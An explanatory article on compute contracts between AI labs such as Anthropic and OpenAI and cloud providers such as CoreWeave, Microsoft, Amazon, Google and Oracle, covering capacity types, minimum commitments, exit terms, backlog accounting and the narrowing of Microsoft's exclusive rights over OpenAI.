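# Compute contracts between AI labs and cloud providers, and who controls the capacity

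## What does a lab buy when it signs a compute contract?

Under a compute contract, a company that develops AI models pays another company for the use of computing machinery. "Compute" means the chips, servers, networks and power needed to train a model and run it for users. The biggest buyers include the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). The seller, or provider, may or may not own the building where the machines stand.

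Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The figure comes from a November 2026 amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Most of the money buys the use of capacity rather than ownership of it, so the security of a lab's access depends on what the provider has promised and what rights it has kept.

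### Why labs rent

The most obvious reason for a lab to sign a compute contract is capital. Landlords, developers, chip lessors and cloud companies put up the money for the buildings and hardware, and they can raise it because the lab has promised to pay. A developer, for example, can use the signed lease to get a construction loan from a bank. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the leases it had signed by the end of June but that had not yet begun were worth $321.4 billion, according to prospectus figures cited in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

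Renting compute is also quicker than building from nothing, though far from instant. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its compute and that it had underestimated its needs in the past. It now commits to buildings early and puts off the larger spending on chips, but it still has to contract for compute 12 to 18 months before the machines are available.

A lab also buys the provider's skill in building and running the machines. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors in its prospectus that it spares customers the complexity of assembling, deploying and managing the machines themselves. As evidence, it noted that three of its five largest customers by contract value had signed for more capacity within a year of their first purchase. But CoreWeave is describing a service it sells, and a general shortage of chips would produce the same pattern.

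Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the arrangement has a weakness, since the lab's debts to its suppliers are fixed while its own customers can leave at any time. The contracts also run for very different lengths. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom last five years and some of its power and facility terms last 20, so the lab could still be paying for electricity at a site after several generations of chips have been replaced.

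Between renting from a cloud company and owning a data center there is some middle ground. Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly and to house them in dedicated facilities, under a program that it calls Anthropic Direct. Outside partners find the land and the power and run the site. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the purpose is to reduce the lab's dependence on suppliers that compete with it. (The total in that headline predates the November amendment.)

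### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

Those competing suppliers are the hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google. AI labs are only one of the many kinds of customers they serve. Amazon also rents out its own Trainium chips, and Google its own TPUs. All three companies have invested in Anthropic, buy its models and develop competing AI products. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could "gain insight" into its business and its compute requirements. Prospectuses routinely list possible risks, so the warning is not evidence that any of the three has done this, but the conflict of interest it describes is real.

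A neocloud is a newer cloud provider that mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave, the best-known example, sells no frontier model of its own, so it has less reason to want a lab's machines for itself. But unlike Amazon, it depends on a handful of customers. Microsoft was the largest in both 2023 and 2024.

That last fact also shows why the two groups are hard to separate. Hyperscalers short of capacity rent it from neoclouds, so a lab that signs with a hyperscaler may end up on machines that a third company operates. CoreWeave reported in its results for the fourth quarter of 2025 that it had expanded its business with both of its existing hyperscaler customers. Some providers belong to neither group, such as SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic.

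### On-demand, interruptible and reserved capacity

With on-demand capacity, a customer starts a machine when it wants one, pays for the hours it uses and shuts it down when finished. The provider does not promise that a machine will be available when the customer asks, but it ordinarily does not take a machine back once the customer has it.

Interruptible capacity, which cloud companies often sell as "spot", is cheaper because the provider can take the machine back when it wants it for someone else, sometimes with two minutes' warning or less. This works well for jobs that can stop and resume, such as preparing data or running many small experiments. It is a poor fit for a large training run, which spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that have to keep in step. If the provider takes some of them back, the rest sit idle until the job restarts from its last saved copy.

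Reserved capacity is a set of specified machines that the provider sets aside for one customer for an agreed term. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, is one of the few such contracts that outsiders can read. It defines reserved instances as "the exclusive use of a specified amount and type of compute configuration". It also covers on-demand use, so a customer can hold a fixed block of machines and rent more by the hour when it runs short.

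Labs reserve partly for price. Anthropic disclosed that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year ones, and it named that expense as a main cause of its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. ("Short-term" here still means a commitment, only a brief one, so the comparison is not with on-demand rental.)

The other motive is to have machines at all. In *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, CoreWeave's management said it was signing new reserved contracts for older chips before their current users had given them up, and that customers had already taken nearly all of the new capacity planned for 2026. A lab without a reservation may therefore find little to rent at any price. A lab can also reserve machines that don't exist yet. CoreWeave must deliver the capacity and meet its availability requirements before it can earn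 the revenue it expects from committed contracts.

### Who installs the software, and who can see the work

Contracts also differ in how much of the software the provider runs. In a managed cloud service, the provider installs the software beneath the lab's own program, typically including the software that divides a physical machine among several customers, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines, and tools for storage and monitoring. The lab supplies its model code and data. This arrangement may make the provider's engineers technically able to see what the machines are doing, so the lab relies on encryption, access controls and contractual promises to keep them out.

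Bare metal means the customer runs its own software directly on the machine, with no provider software dividing the machine among customers. The provider looks after the building, power, cooling and repairs. OpenAI bought this kind of service from CoreWeave in May 2025. OpenAI is "solely responsible" for the software environment it deploys, and CoreWeave supplies the technicians who replace broken parts, a service the data-center trade calls smart hands.

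CoreWeave may not access or use the data that OpenAI processes on the machines unless the law or a binding official demand requires it. In that case, it must give OpenAI written notice and help it seek a protective order. CoreWeave may collect statistics on its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilization, provided that nobody could reconstruct OpenAI's data from them. Utilization figures show how heavily OpenAI is using the machines, which would be useful to a rival, and Anthropic's warning about the hyperscalers concerns this sort of knowledge. All these limits are promises about what CoreWeave's staff may do, and those staff still have physical custody of the machines.

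A lab that rents from several providers can use its own software to decide where each job runs. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns jobs among the machines it already has, across four families of chips and different clouds. It uses this software to hold down costs and to avoid depending on any one supplier.

### How the contract fits together

Large compute deals usually combine several sets of terms. A master services agreement sets general terms such as confidentiality, liability and the grounds for ending the relationship. Each order form signed under it fixes the quantities, dates and prices for a particular block of capacity, so a lab that wants more machines can sign another one without renegotiating the whole contract. Service-level terms set how reliably the machines must run and what the customer gets if they fall short.

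The OpenAI–CoreWeave agreement follows this plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it on May 7, 2025, and it took effect the next day, when Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, signed. Outsiders can read it because CoreWeave had listed on Nasdaq that March, and US rules require listed companies to file contracts material to their business. The agreement required CoreWeave to get OpenAI's written consent before filing the terms, but OpenAI could not unreasonably withhold it.

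CoreWeave filed the text with gaps, each of which it marked with an asterisk in brackets. A notice at the top explains that the missing information is immaterial and of a type that the company keeps private. "Immaterial" is CoreWeave's own judgment, and the gaps fall in places that matter a good deal to anyone asking who controls the capacity. They include:

- the number of days that a party has to put a breach right;
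- the cap on each side's liability;
- what OpenAI owes if CoreWeave ends the contract because OpenAI has not paid;
- the names of the subcontractors that OpenAI has approved.

The filing also omits several whole documents. It lists the service-level agreement, acceptable use policy, maintenance policy and security standards by title only, and it includes no order form.

The missing order form is the most serious gap. It sets out the machines, the fees and the technical specifications that CoreWeave may not change without OpenAI's consent. If the documents conflict, the order form prevails, followed by the exhibits and addenda, then the body of the agreement, and last CoreWeave's technical documentation. The published text is the body, and the companies have not released the order form or the exhibits and addenda that override it. Readers can therefore learn the general terms, but cannot rule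 out that an order form sets different terms for a particular block of machines.

The May text does not necessarily govern everything between the two companies. CoreWeave (2025) had announced an earlier deal on March 10, 2025, for "dedicated compute capacity" to train and serve OpenAI's models. In September, CoreWeave (2025) counted three deals, from March, May and September, without stating which terms applied to which. The March contract probably continued alongside the May one, and the two may differ. The May agreement has a standard clause under which it supersedes earlier agreements on the same subject, but a CoreWeave loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, with calculations that run into 2026, refers to a separate OpenAI master services agreement dated March 7, 2025, and to an amendment to it.

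Most of the contract wording open to inspection comes from neoclouds, so it is a poor guide to what a hyperscaler, with more bargaining power and AI products of its own, would accept. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is also on file, under the same notice about omissions. Much less is public about the largest deals. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by a commentator writing as capefearadvisors, observes that Anthropic's arrangements with Google and Amazon appear in those suppliers' filings only inside company-wide totals, while smaller providers name their contracts individually. This is probably because a single deal could decide whether a neocloud succeeds, whereas for Google it is one line of business among many.

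### What ownership leaves undecided

CoreWeave owns the systems that OpenAI uses, apart from any intellectual property in them that belongs to OpenAI. But an owner who rents something out gives up some control over it, and in a compute contract, at least five powers can each go to either the provider or the lab.

One form of control is the power to set priorities, which means deciding whose work gets machines first when there are not enough for everyone. A provider may rank its customers, and a lab may rank its own teams within the capacity it has reserved. The power to interrupt, which engineers call preemption, goes further because whoever holds it can take machines away from a job that is already running.

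Suspension and termination affect the whole service. A provider that suspends a customer stops the service temporarily, but the contract remains in force. Termination ends the contract, either for cause, after a serious breach that the other side has not fixed in the time allowed, or for convenience, which requires only notice. The fifth power is to change the terms, such as the price or the specification of the machines, during the contract.

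A contract can give a party some of these powers without the others. For example, a provider may be able to end the contract even if it has no right to interrupt a single job, and a lab may have exclusive use of its machines but no way to get better ones.

Since no contract covers every eventuality, someone also holds residual control, the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Economists who study incomplete contracts usually assign it to the owner of the asset. Suppose OpenAI wants stricter security around its machines than the agreed standards require. Under the May agreement, this counts as a request for a new feature. Once both sides have signed an order form or an addendum, CoreWeave has to provide the feature at cost plus a margin, unless that is technologically or commercially impracticable. If CoreWeave declines the request as impracticable and OpenAI disagrees, the two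 must meet within ten days and agree on a reasonable alternative. The published wording has no tiebreaker if they fail to agree, although the clause ends in a redaction that might contain one. Without one, the machines stay as they are, so CoreWeave has residual control on this point. CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written consent to swap in hardware that departs from the technical specifications, so a deadlock over such a change would leave OpenAI with the machines it ordered.

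## How much must a lab pay, and when may it leave?

OpenAI can require CoreWeave to provide the machines it ordered, but it must also keep paying for them. A compute contract's headline figure often doesn't show how much the lab owes or what would release it from the contract. Some headline figures are minimums that the lab must pay however its business goes. Others are ceilings it may never reach, or totals the companies announced without publishing the contract.

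| Lab | Provider | Amount | End date | Kind of figure | The lab's way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion of additional Azure cloud services | Not published | Announced purchase commitment | Not published |
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion | About five years from 2027 | Reported total | Not published |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion over three deals | Between 2029 and 2031 | Ceiling | Under the May 2025 agreement: a serious breach that CoreWeave does not fix, or an interruption beyond its control that lasts 30 days |
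| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion, plus $100 billion added later | Seven years from November 2025; eight years from February 2026 for the addition | Announced totals | Not published |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Minimum | A serious breach that Google does not fix |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Minimum | A serious breach that Amazon does not fix |
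| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | Minimum | A serious breach that Microsoft does not fix; Anthropic may also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

The evidence for Anthropic is better than for OpenAI because Anthropic's prospectus describes each contract's minimum, dates and exits, and investors can sue over a misstatement in a prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes the three minimums from the prospectus amendment of November 2, 2026. The minimums had changed within a week. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) uses the October version, which put Anthropic's minimum payment to Google at $114.5 billion and the end of the Microsoft contract in May 2033. The Google minimum then rose, probably because the two companies were still amending their deal in October.

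The OpenAI–Oracle deal is the largest in the table and one of the least documented. In July 2025 the companies announced plans to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of data-center capacity in the United States. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.) In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power over roughly five years, starting in 2027. OpenAI then described the partnership as worth more than $300 billion. Spread evenly, that is about $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was around $13 billion. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether $300 billion is a minimum, or what OpenAI would owe if Oracle's buildings were late or OpenAI needed less computing power than it expected. The companies have since revised some of their plans.

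OpenAI's three CoreWeave deals were for up to $11.9 billion, $4 billion and $6.5 billion. OpenAI could pay less than these amounts, but the order forms that would show how much less are missing from the public file. The $250 billion that OpenAI is to spend with Microsoft is on top of what it was already buying, and the companies have given no timetable for it.

The spending reported in a headline can also differ widely from the contractual minimum. Zinner's newsletter had earlier cited a report that Anthropic would spend $200 billion on Google's cloud over five years. The October prospectus gave the $114.5 billion minimum over a little more than seven years. Zinner declined to call the $200 billion figure wrong, since the two figures may cover different agreements.

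### Why the totals for Anthropic range from $518 billion to $900 billion

Journalists worked from successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carried a Reuters report, based on a confidential draft, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. The first public version, on October 26, left the total blank, so reporters calculated their own. Kahn reported at least $475 billion for cloud services and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Forlini reported $542 billion to $567 billion. On November 2 Anthropic filled in the total as $895.4 billion. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

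Some of the increase is new business. Global Data Center Hub found that agreements Anthropic signed or amended after June 30 added about $245 billion in minimum obligations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX at nearly $45 billion, and by October they had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice.

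The reporters also counted different things. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a service, such as cloud computing. A lease is a promise to rent specific equipment or buildings, and under US accounting rules it stays off the tenant's balance sheet until the owner hands over the property. A company that has signed both discloses them separately. At the end of June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments as well as the $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun. Those two figures and the later $245 billion add up to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the categories overlap, so the total isn't reliable.

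Several totals combine minimums with other figures, such as ceilings and estimates. Kahn reported that Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. The October minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft come to $269.4 billion, and the remaining $120.5 billion equals the SpaceX ceiling, so "at least" is too strong. Forlini's range includes $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031. That figure is Anthropic's estimate and depends on prices and on how much capacity arrives. Anthropic leaves it out of its table of obligations.

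The rest of Forlini's total is a $417 billion deal that Anthropic signed on December 31, 2025, according to the article. That date cannot be right if Global Data Center Hub read the same prospectus correctly, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases totaled only about $105 billion that day. In that case, most of the $417 billion must come from contracts that Anthropic signed during 2026.

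Anthropic may not have to pay all of even its own $895.4 billion total. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) highlights a figure that Anthropic added on November 2, which shows that about $213.8 billion of the total is for arrangements that can already be terminated or that will begin only if certain conditions are met. The other $681.6 billion or so is on firmer terms. The minimums owed to the three hyperscalers add up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the total.

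The payments also stretch over almost two decades. EconoTimes reported that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the remaining half falls between 2031 and 2045.

### How a minimum commitment works

A minimum commitment is a sum the customer owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Natural gas contracts have long included such terms, called take-or-pay.

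Suppose a lab promises to spend at least $12 billion a year with a provider. The provider bills the lab's usage at the contract price. If the year's bills come to only $9 billion, the provider also charges the lab the missing $3 billion, a payment often called a true-up. The lab has then paid $12 billion for $9 billion worth of computing, so each unit has cost it a third more than the contract price. If it had used only $6 billion worth, each unit would have cost twice the contract price. A lab that uses $13 billion worth pays $13 billion and owes no true-up.

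The commitment also discourages a lab from sending work to other providers. In the example, the last $3 billion worth of computing costs the lab nothing extra, since it will owe the money anyway. A rival could offer the same machines at half the price and still not win that work, because the lab would be paying the rival on top of the $12 billion. A large enough minimum can tie a lab to a provider without any promise of exclusivity, though only for that volume of work.

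Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon both include a true-up, which requires it to pay any shortfall against its minimum spending, subject to what Zinner calls certain adjustments and exceptions. Sean calculated that, spread evenly, the minimums come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. The payments will probably start lower and rise as the providers hand over more machines. If a lab has to meet a target every year, it pays for each year it falls short, whereas a lab with a single target for the whole term can catch up later. The reported minimums are totals for the whole term, and don't show whether Anthropic also has to meet annual targets.

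Under its May 2025 agreement with CoreWeave, OpenAI may not lease or resell the computing service to outsiders unless both companies agree. It may run its own products on the machines and sell those products to its customers, and companies under common ownership with OpenAI may also use the service. If demand for ChatGPT fell, OpenAI would need CoreWeave's permission to recover part of the cost by renting idle machines to another lab.

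A lab can also owe more than its minimum. Some of Anthropic's power and data-center arrangements combine take-or-pay payments with prices that rise every year and fuel costs that the supplier passes on without a cap, according to Global Data Center Hub. Some of the planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, so a jump in gas prices would raise Anthropic's bill even if it used no more computing. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-center company's payments for power.

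Fixed bills of this kind help a lab while it is growing. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 160% of its revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, mainly because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered. In the third quarter the share rose from 48% to 58%, as the company bought extra capacity at short notice. If a lab's sales fall, a fixed bill takes up more of its revenue. Had Anthropic's third-quarter revenue been a quarter lower and its compute bill the same, compute would have taken about 78% of revenue.

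### When the provider breaks the contract

None of Anthropic's three hyperscaler contracts lets it leave just because it needs less compute than it expected. It can end each of them only if the provider commits a serious breach and then fails to put it right. (The Microsoft contract has a further exit for capacity that never arrives.)

To leave over a provider's breach, a lab must usually notify the provider in writing and give it a fixed period to fix the problem. The lab may terminate only if the provider fails to do so. This favors the provider, because a failure fixed in time doesn't release the lab, however much work the lab lost. If the lab does leave and a court later decides that the breach wasn't serious enough, the lab itself will have broken the contract and may owe damages for the remaining years.

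The dispute is therefore likely to be about what counts as serious. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI settles part of this in advance by making any material violation of the order form, the maintenance policy, the data-protection terms or the technical documentation a material breach of the whole agreement. This binds both companies, and it helps OpenAI, which can point to a specific broken promise about its machines without showing that the whole relationship has failed. The companies could still argue over what is "material", and CoreWeave has redacted the number of days allowed for repairs.

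### When the capacity is late or never arrives

Much of the capacity in these contracts did not exist when the lab signed. Microsoft and Anthropic, for example, signed in November 2025, and the contract's term began a year later. Anthropic may cancel any tranche (a separately scheduled block of capacity) that Microsoft has not delivered and keep the rest. The accounts of the Google and Amazon contracts mention no such right. A long enough failure to deliver might be a serious breach of those contracts, but Anthropic would then have to prove the breach and wait for the repair period to pass.

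Delays are common enough for this to matter. Microsoft told investors in late October 2026 that some chips it rents from other companies were arriving late, Sean reported, though nothing suggests those chips were meant for Anthropic. CoreWeave had a similar problem in 2025, when a developer fell behind on one of its data centers. The affected customer agreed to take the machines later and extend the contract, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the deal.

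That customer's decision is easy to understand, because a right to cancel is worth most to a lab that has ordered too much. A lab that is short of compute recovers or avoids the payment by cancelling, but it still lacks the machines. It then has to find replacements at the higher short-term price. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Compensation for late delivery would help, and compute contracts may well provide for it, but the delivery terms of the OpenAI–CoreWeave deals belong in the order forms, which are unpublished.

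### When nobody is at fault

Contracts normally excuse the provider for as long as an event outside its control, such as a flood or a war, interrupts service. Lawyers call this force majeure. Under section 13(c) of the May agreement between OpenAI and CoreWeave, OpenAI may leave if such an interruption lasts 30 days.

Even before then, OpenAI owes no fees for service that CoreWeave has suspended because of a force majeure event, and payments resume only when the machines are back. CoreWeave must notify OpenAI immediately and use its best efforts to restore service, but OpenAI gets no replacement capacity under these terms. If an outage ended after 29 days, OpenAI would have saved the fees but lost most of a month's work, and the contract would continue.

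### When a condition fails

A lab's commitment can also lapse before it takes effect if a condition in the contract is not met. Anthropic's agreement with the neocloud Lambda depends in part on a building that Lambda does not yet control. If Lambda fails to secure the lease, $34.9 billion of the commitment lapses, Cape Fear Advisors reported, and Anthropic would have to look elsewhere for the machines. A provider that breaches a contract may have to compensate the lab, but when a condition fails, usually neither side owes the other anything.

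The deal with Nscale, a British neocloud, is less clear-cut. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, reported that Anthropic would spend $45 billion over six years to rent capacity at a campus in West Virginia. Nscale has to use its "best efforts" to raise the money for the project, so if lenders turned Nscale down after a genuine attempt, Anthropic might have no claim against it. Anthropic's commitment to the chipmaker AMD also depends on the two companies meeting certain terms on price, financing and capacity.

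Anthropic warned investors that if its suppliers could not get financing, capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Elon Musk said in October 2026 that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies with no substantial revenue outside AI data centers, and predicted that many neoclouds would fail. Musk has an interest in this prediction, because his own company sells capacity to Anthropic, which would need more of it if neoclouds failed. But the prediction points to a real weakness in the $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable arrangements. Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that sum by the end of September 2027, so investors will not know for some time how much of the capacity will be delivered.

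If the conditions fail, a lab would be freed from up to a quarter of its commitments. That could help a lab in financial trouble, but a fast-growing lab would be short of machines it had counted on, perhaps with only a year or so to replace them.

### What is the debt worth if the lab cannot pay?

A minimum commitment entitles a supplier to payment, but Zinner points out that it does not guarantee Anthropic will have the money when payment is due.

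Anthropic should be able to pay what it owes for the next year or two. At the end of September 2026 it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Sean calculated that this was 2.1 times the $70.7 billion it owed over the following 12 months. On November 17, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, for at most $62.5 billion. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling about 956 million at $83, for $79.4 billion before fees. Adding that amount to the September cash, investments and available credit brings the total to roughly three times what it owed over those 12 months.

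The later years are harder to pay for. If Anthropic incurs $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the first 12 months, the remainder averages about $117 billion a year. Four times its third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. Some of the later commitments may lapse if their conditions aren't met, but Anthropic still has to grow a great deal to pay for compute on that scale, as it told investors.

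Anthropic also has few long-term commitments from its own customers to set against these bills. Kahn reported that in June 2026 Anthropic's customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services. The company has been trying to move its business customers onto multi-year deals that offer lower prices in return for minimum payments, which would pass some of the risk to them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company allows for this danger by planning around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. This is some reassurance, but he spoke before Anthropic signed most of the contracts described here. Its purchase commitments rose almost fivefold in the next six months. If its forecasts rose as quickly, the margin of safety may be as wide as before, though outsiders cannot check.

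If a lab ran short of money, it and the provider would probably negotiate first. The provider might prefer to accept less money, a later schedule or a smaller order than to sue its largest customer. If talks failed, it could sue for the shortfall. In natural gas cases, US courts have generally treated a take-or-pay payment as one of two ways to perform the contract, rather than as a penalty for breaking it, which makes the payment easier to enforce. Nobody seems to have tested that reasoning on an AI contract of this size.

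A lab's bankruptcy would weaken the provider's position considerably. A company reorganizing under US bankruptcy law can reject a contract with the court's approval. The provider can then claim damages, but ordinarily has no collateral, so it shares whatever is left with the other unsecured creditors. A landlord does worse, because the law caps its claim for future rent at between one and three years' rent, depending on how long the lease had left to run. The landlord could therefore lose most of the rent promised under a 20-year data-center lease.

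The provider would at least get its machines back and could rent them to someone else. Their value would depend on why the lab failed. If the lab had lost its customers to a competitor, that competitor might want the chips. But if demand for AI had fallen overall, many labs would be giving up capacity at once, and rents would be low just when the provider needed a new tenant. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear. A gas-fired power plant built for a single data center has an even narrower market, which is why Global Data Center Hub argues that a 20-year power contract depends mostly on the tenant's ability to keep paying.

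### How Oracle and Microsoft report the money

Providers report these contracts to investors long before they receive the money. Oracle and Microsoft both publish a figure called remaining performance obligations, which investors often call backlog. It is the value of contracted work that the company has not yet recognized as revenue. The figure measures future sales, not cash, and the amount moves into revenue gradually as the provider delivers the service.

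The OpenAI contracts have greatly increased cloud providers' backlogs. Oracle's rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025, just before its $300 billion deal with OpenAI became public. Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $625 billion at the end of December 2025 and said that about 45% of it, or some $280 billion, came from OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business depends less on one lab's minimum. Anthropic's $110.0 billion equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion backlog that Amazon reported for that business at the end of September 2026.

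Under accounting rules, a provider can count a contract in its backlog only if the contract is enforceable and the customer will probably pay. If the customer can leave without a substantial penalty, the provider normally counts only the period before the customer can leave. A minimum commitment therefore adds far more to the backlog than a contract with the same stated value and an easy exit, which gives providers a reason to insist on minimums.

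Accounting rules do not require the provider to reduce its reported backlog in proportion to the risk of default. A contract that the customer will probably honor is counted at the full price the provider expects to earn, just like one from a customer whose credit is beyond doubt. The provider does not have to reconsider every quarter whether the customer will pay, only when there are signs of a significant change in the facts. A lab's finances could therefore deteriorate for some time before the provider's backlog reflected it.

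## What exclusive rights did providers hold, and what is left of them?

An exclusive right limits or removes a lab's freedom to send work to other providers, whereas a minimum commitment only makes doing so expensive. Microsoft held exclusive rights over OpenAI for several years and gave up most of them in three steps between January 2025 and April 2026.

### Four rights that share a name

Companies describe several different rights as exclusive, and only some of them affect where a lab can train its models.

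A sole supplier is the only company from which the lab may get cloud computing for training and inference (running a finished model for users). If the supplier runs out of machines, the lab has to wait.

A provider with a right of first refusal on new capacity can choose to supply each new block of machines before the lab may buy it elsewhere. Suppose Oracle offers OpenAI 100,000 chips while Microsoft holds this right. OpenAI must take the offer to Microsoft, which can either provide the capacity itself or let OpenAI sign with Oracle. The right still restricts where a lab trains, but it shouldn't leave the lab without machines, since the provider has to supply them or let the lab buy them elsewhere. However, it can discourage rival providers, who may not want to spend months on an offer if Microsoft could take the deal at the last moment.

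An exclusive right to sell covers the lab's products. Many business customers use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model. If one cloud has exclusive rights to the API, other clouds cannot offer it to their customers, but the lab can still train anywhere. The contract may also require the API to run on that cloud's machines even when the lab makes the sale itself, which determines where the lab does part of its inference.

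The weakest of these rights is to receive products first. It delays sales through other clouds and has no effect on training.

### How Microsoft's rights shrank

| Date | Where OpenAI could get compute | Where it could sell | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft | Microsoft was the "preferred" partner | $1 billion of investment | All of OpenAI's cloud business |
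| January 2023 | Microsoft | Both companies could sell, but OpenAI's products ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | A further multibillion-dollar investment | Explicit coverage of research, products and the API |
| January 2025 | Other providers, if Microsoft declined to supply new capacity | API on Azure only | Permission to build capacity, mainly for research and training | A large new Azure order |
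| October 2025 | Any provider | API on Azure only, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | A free choice of suppliers | A $250 billion Azure order and longer rights to OpenAI's technology |
| April 2026 | Any provider | Any cloud, but Azure first | Customers on other clouds, and a cap on what it pays Microsoft | An end to its own payments to OpenAI, and income from OpenAI that no longer depends on technical progress |

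OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its "exclusive cloud provider". OpenAI explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that it decided to license some of its technology because building a product to cover the cost would have meant changing its focus. Microsoft had a weaker position in selling that technology than in supplying cloud services, as Microsoft (2019) called itself only the "preferred partner" for bringing it to market.

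Microsoft (2023) described its exclusive right more precisely when it announced another investment in OpenAI, saying Azure would power "all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services". Research includes training, so OpenAI could not train a model on another company's cloud unless Microsoft agreed.

In January 2025, when OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate, a program to build data centers, Microsoft (2025) said that its exclusivity on new capacity would become a right of first refusal. It had also approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity of its own, "primarily for research and training of models". The need for approval suggests that the earlier terms had restricted OpenAI from building capacity as well as from renting it from other providers. OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure under a contract that ran through 2030.

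Within nine months of the change, OpenAI had signed its three CoreWeave deals and agreed to its purchase from Oracle. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that it had also arranged to run services on Google's cloud. Microsoft presumably either declined to supply this capacity or had already approved the deals. The companies did not announce how long Microsoft had to decide or whether it had to match a rival's price, so it is hard to tell how much the right of first refusal constrained OpenAI.

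### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28 that Microsoft would no longer have its right of first refusal, and Foley reports the same. From then on, Microsoft had no announced right to stop OpenAI from training on another company's machines. Some later accounts wrongly state that Microsoft kept its right of first refusal.

In return, Microsoft got the $250 billion Azure order. GeekWire described the exchange as a significant concession for the sake of certainty. Microsoft also extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products from 2030 to 2032, and those rights now covered models built after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had described in 2019 as a system able to master more fields than any one human.

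The companies left the exclusive right to sell in place but narrowed it. OpenAI could now develop some products jointly with other companies. API products developed this way had to run on Azure, but other products could run on any cloud. OpenAI could also give US national security customers access to its API on whichever cloud they used.

Microsoft's API exclusivity was to last until AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim before it took effect, so neither company could know when the exclusivity would end. The announcement also did not define what counted as an API product, though a good deal of money depended on the distinction.

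### Did the Amazon deal breach Microsoft's rights?

Four months later, OpenAI made a deal with Amazon that tested this line. OpenAI (2026) announced on February 27 that Amazon would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps). The two companies would also create a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it subject to conditions.

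OpenAI and Microsoft tried to prevent a dispute by issuing a joint statement the same day. It said that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs, and that any stateless calls arising from the work with Amazon would run on Azure (OpenAI, 2026). VentureBeat reported that Sam Altman repeated the point in public.

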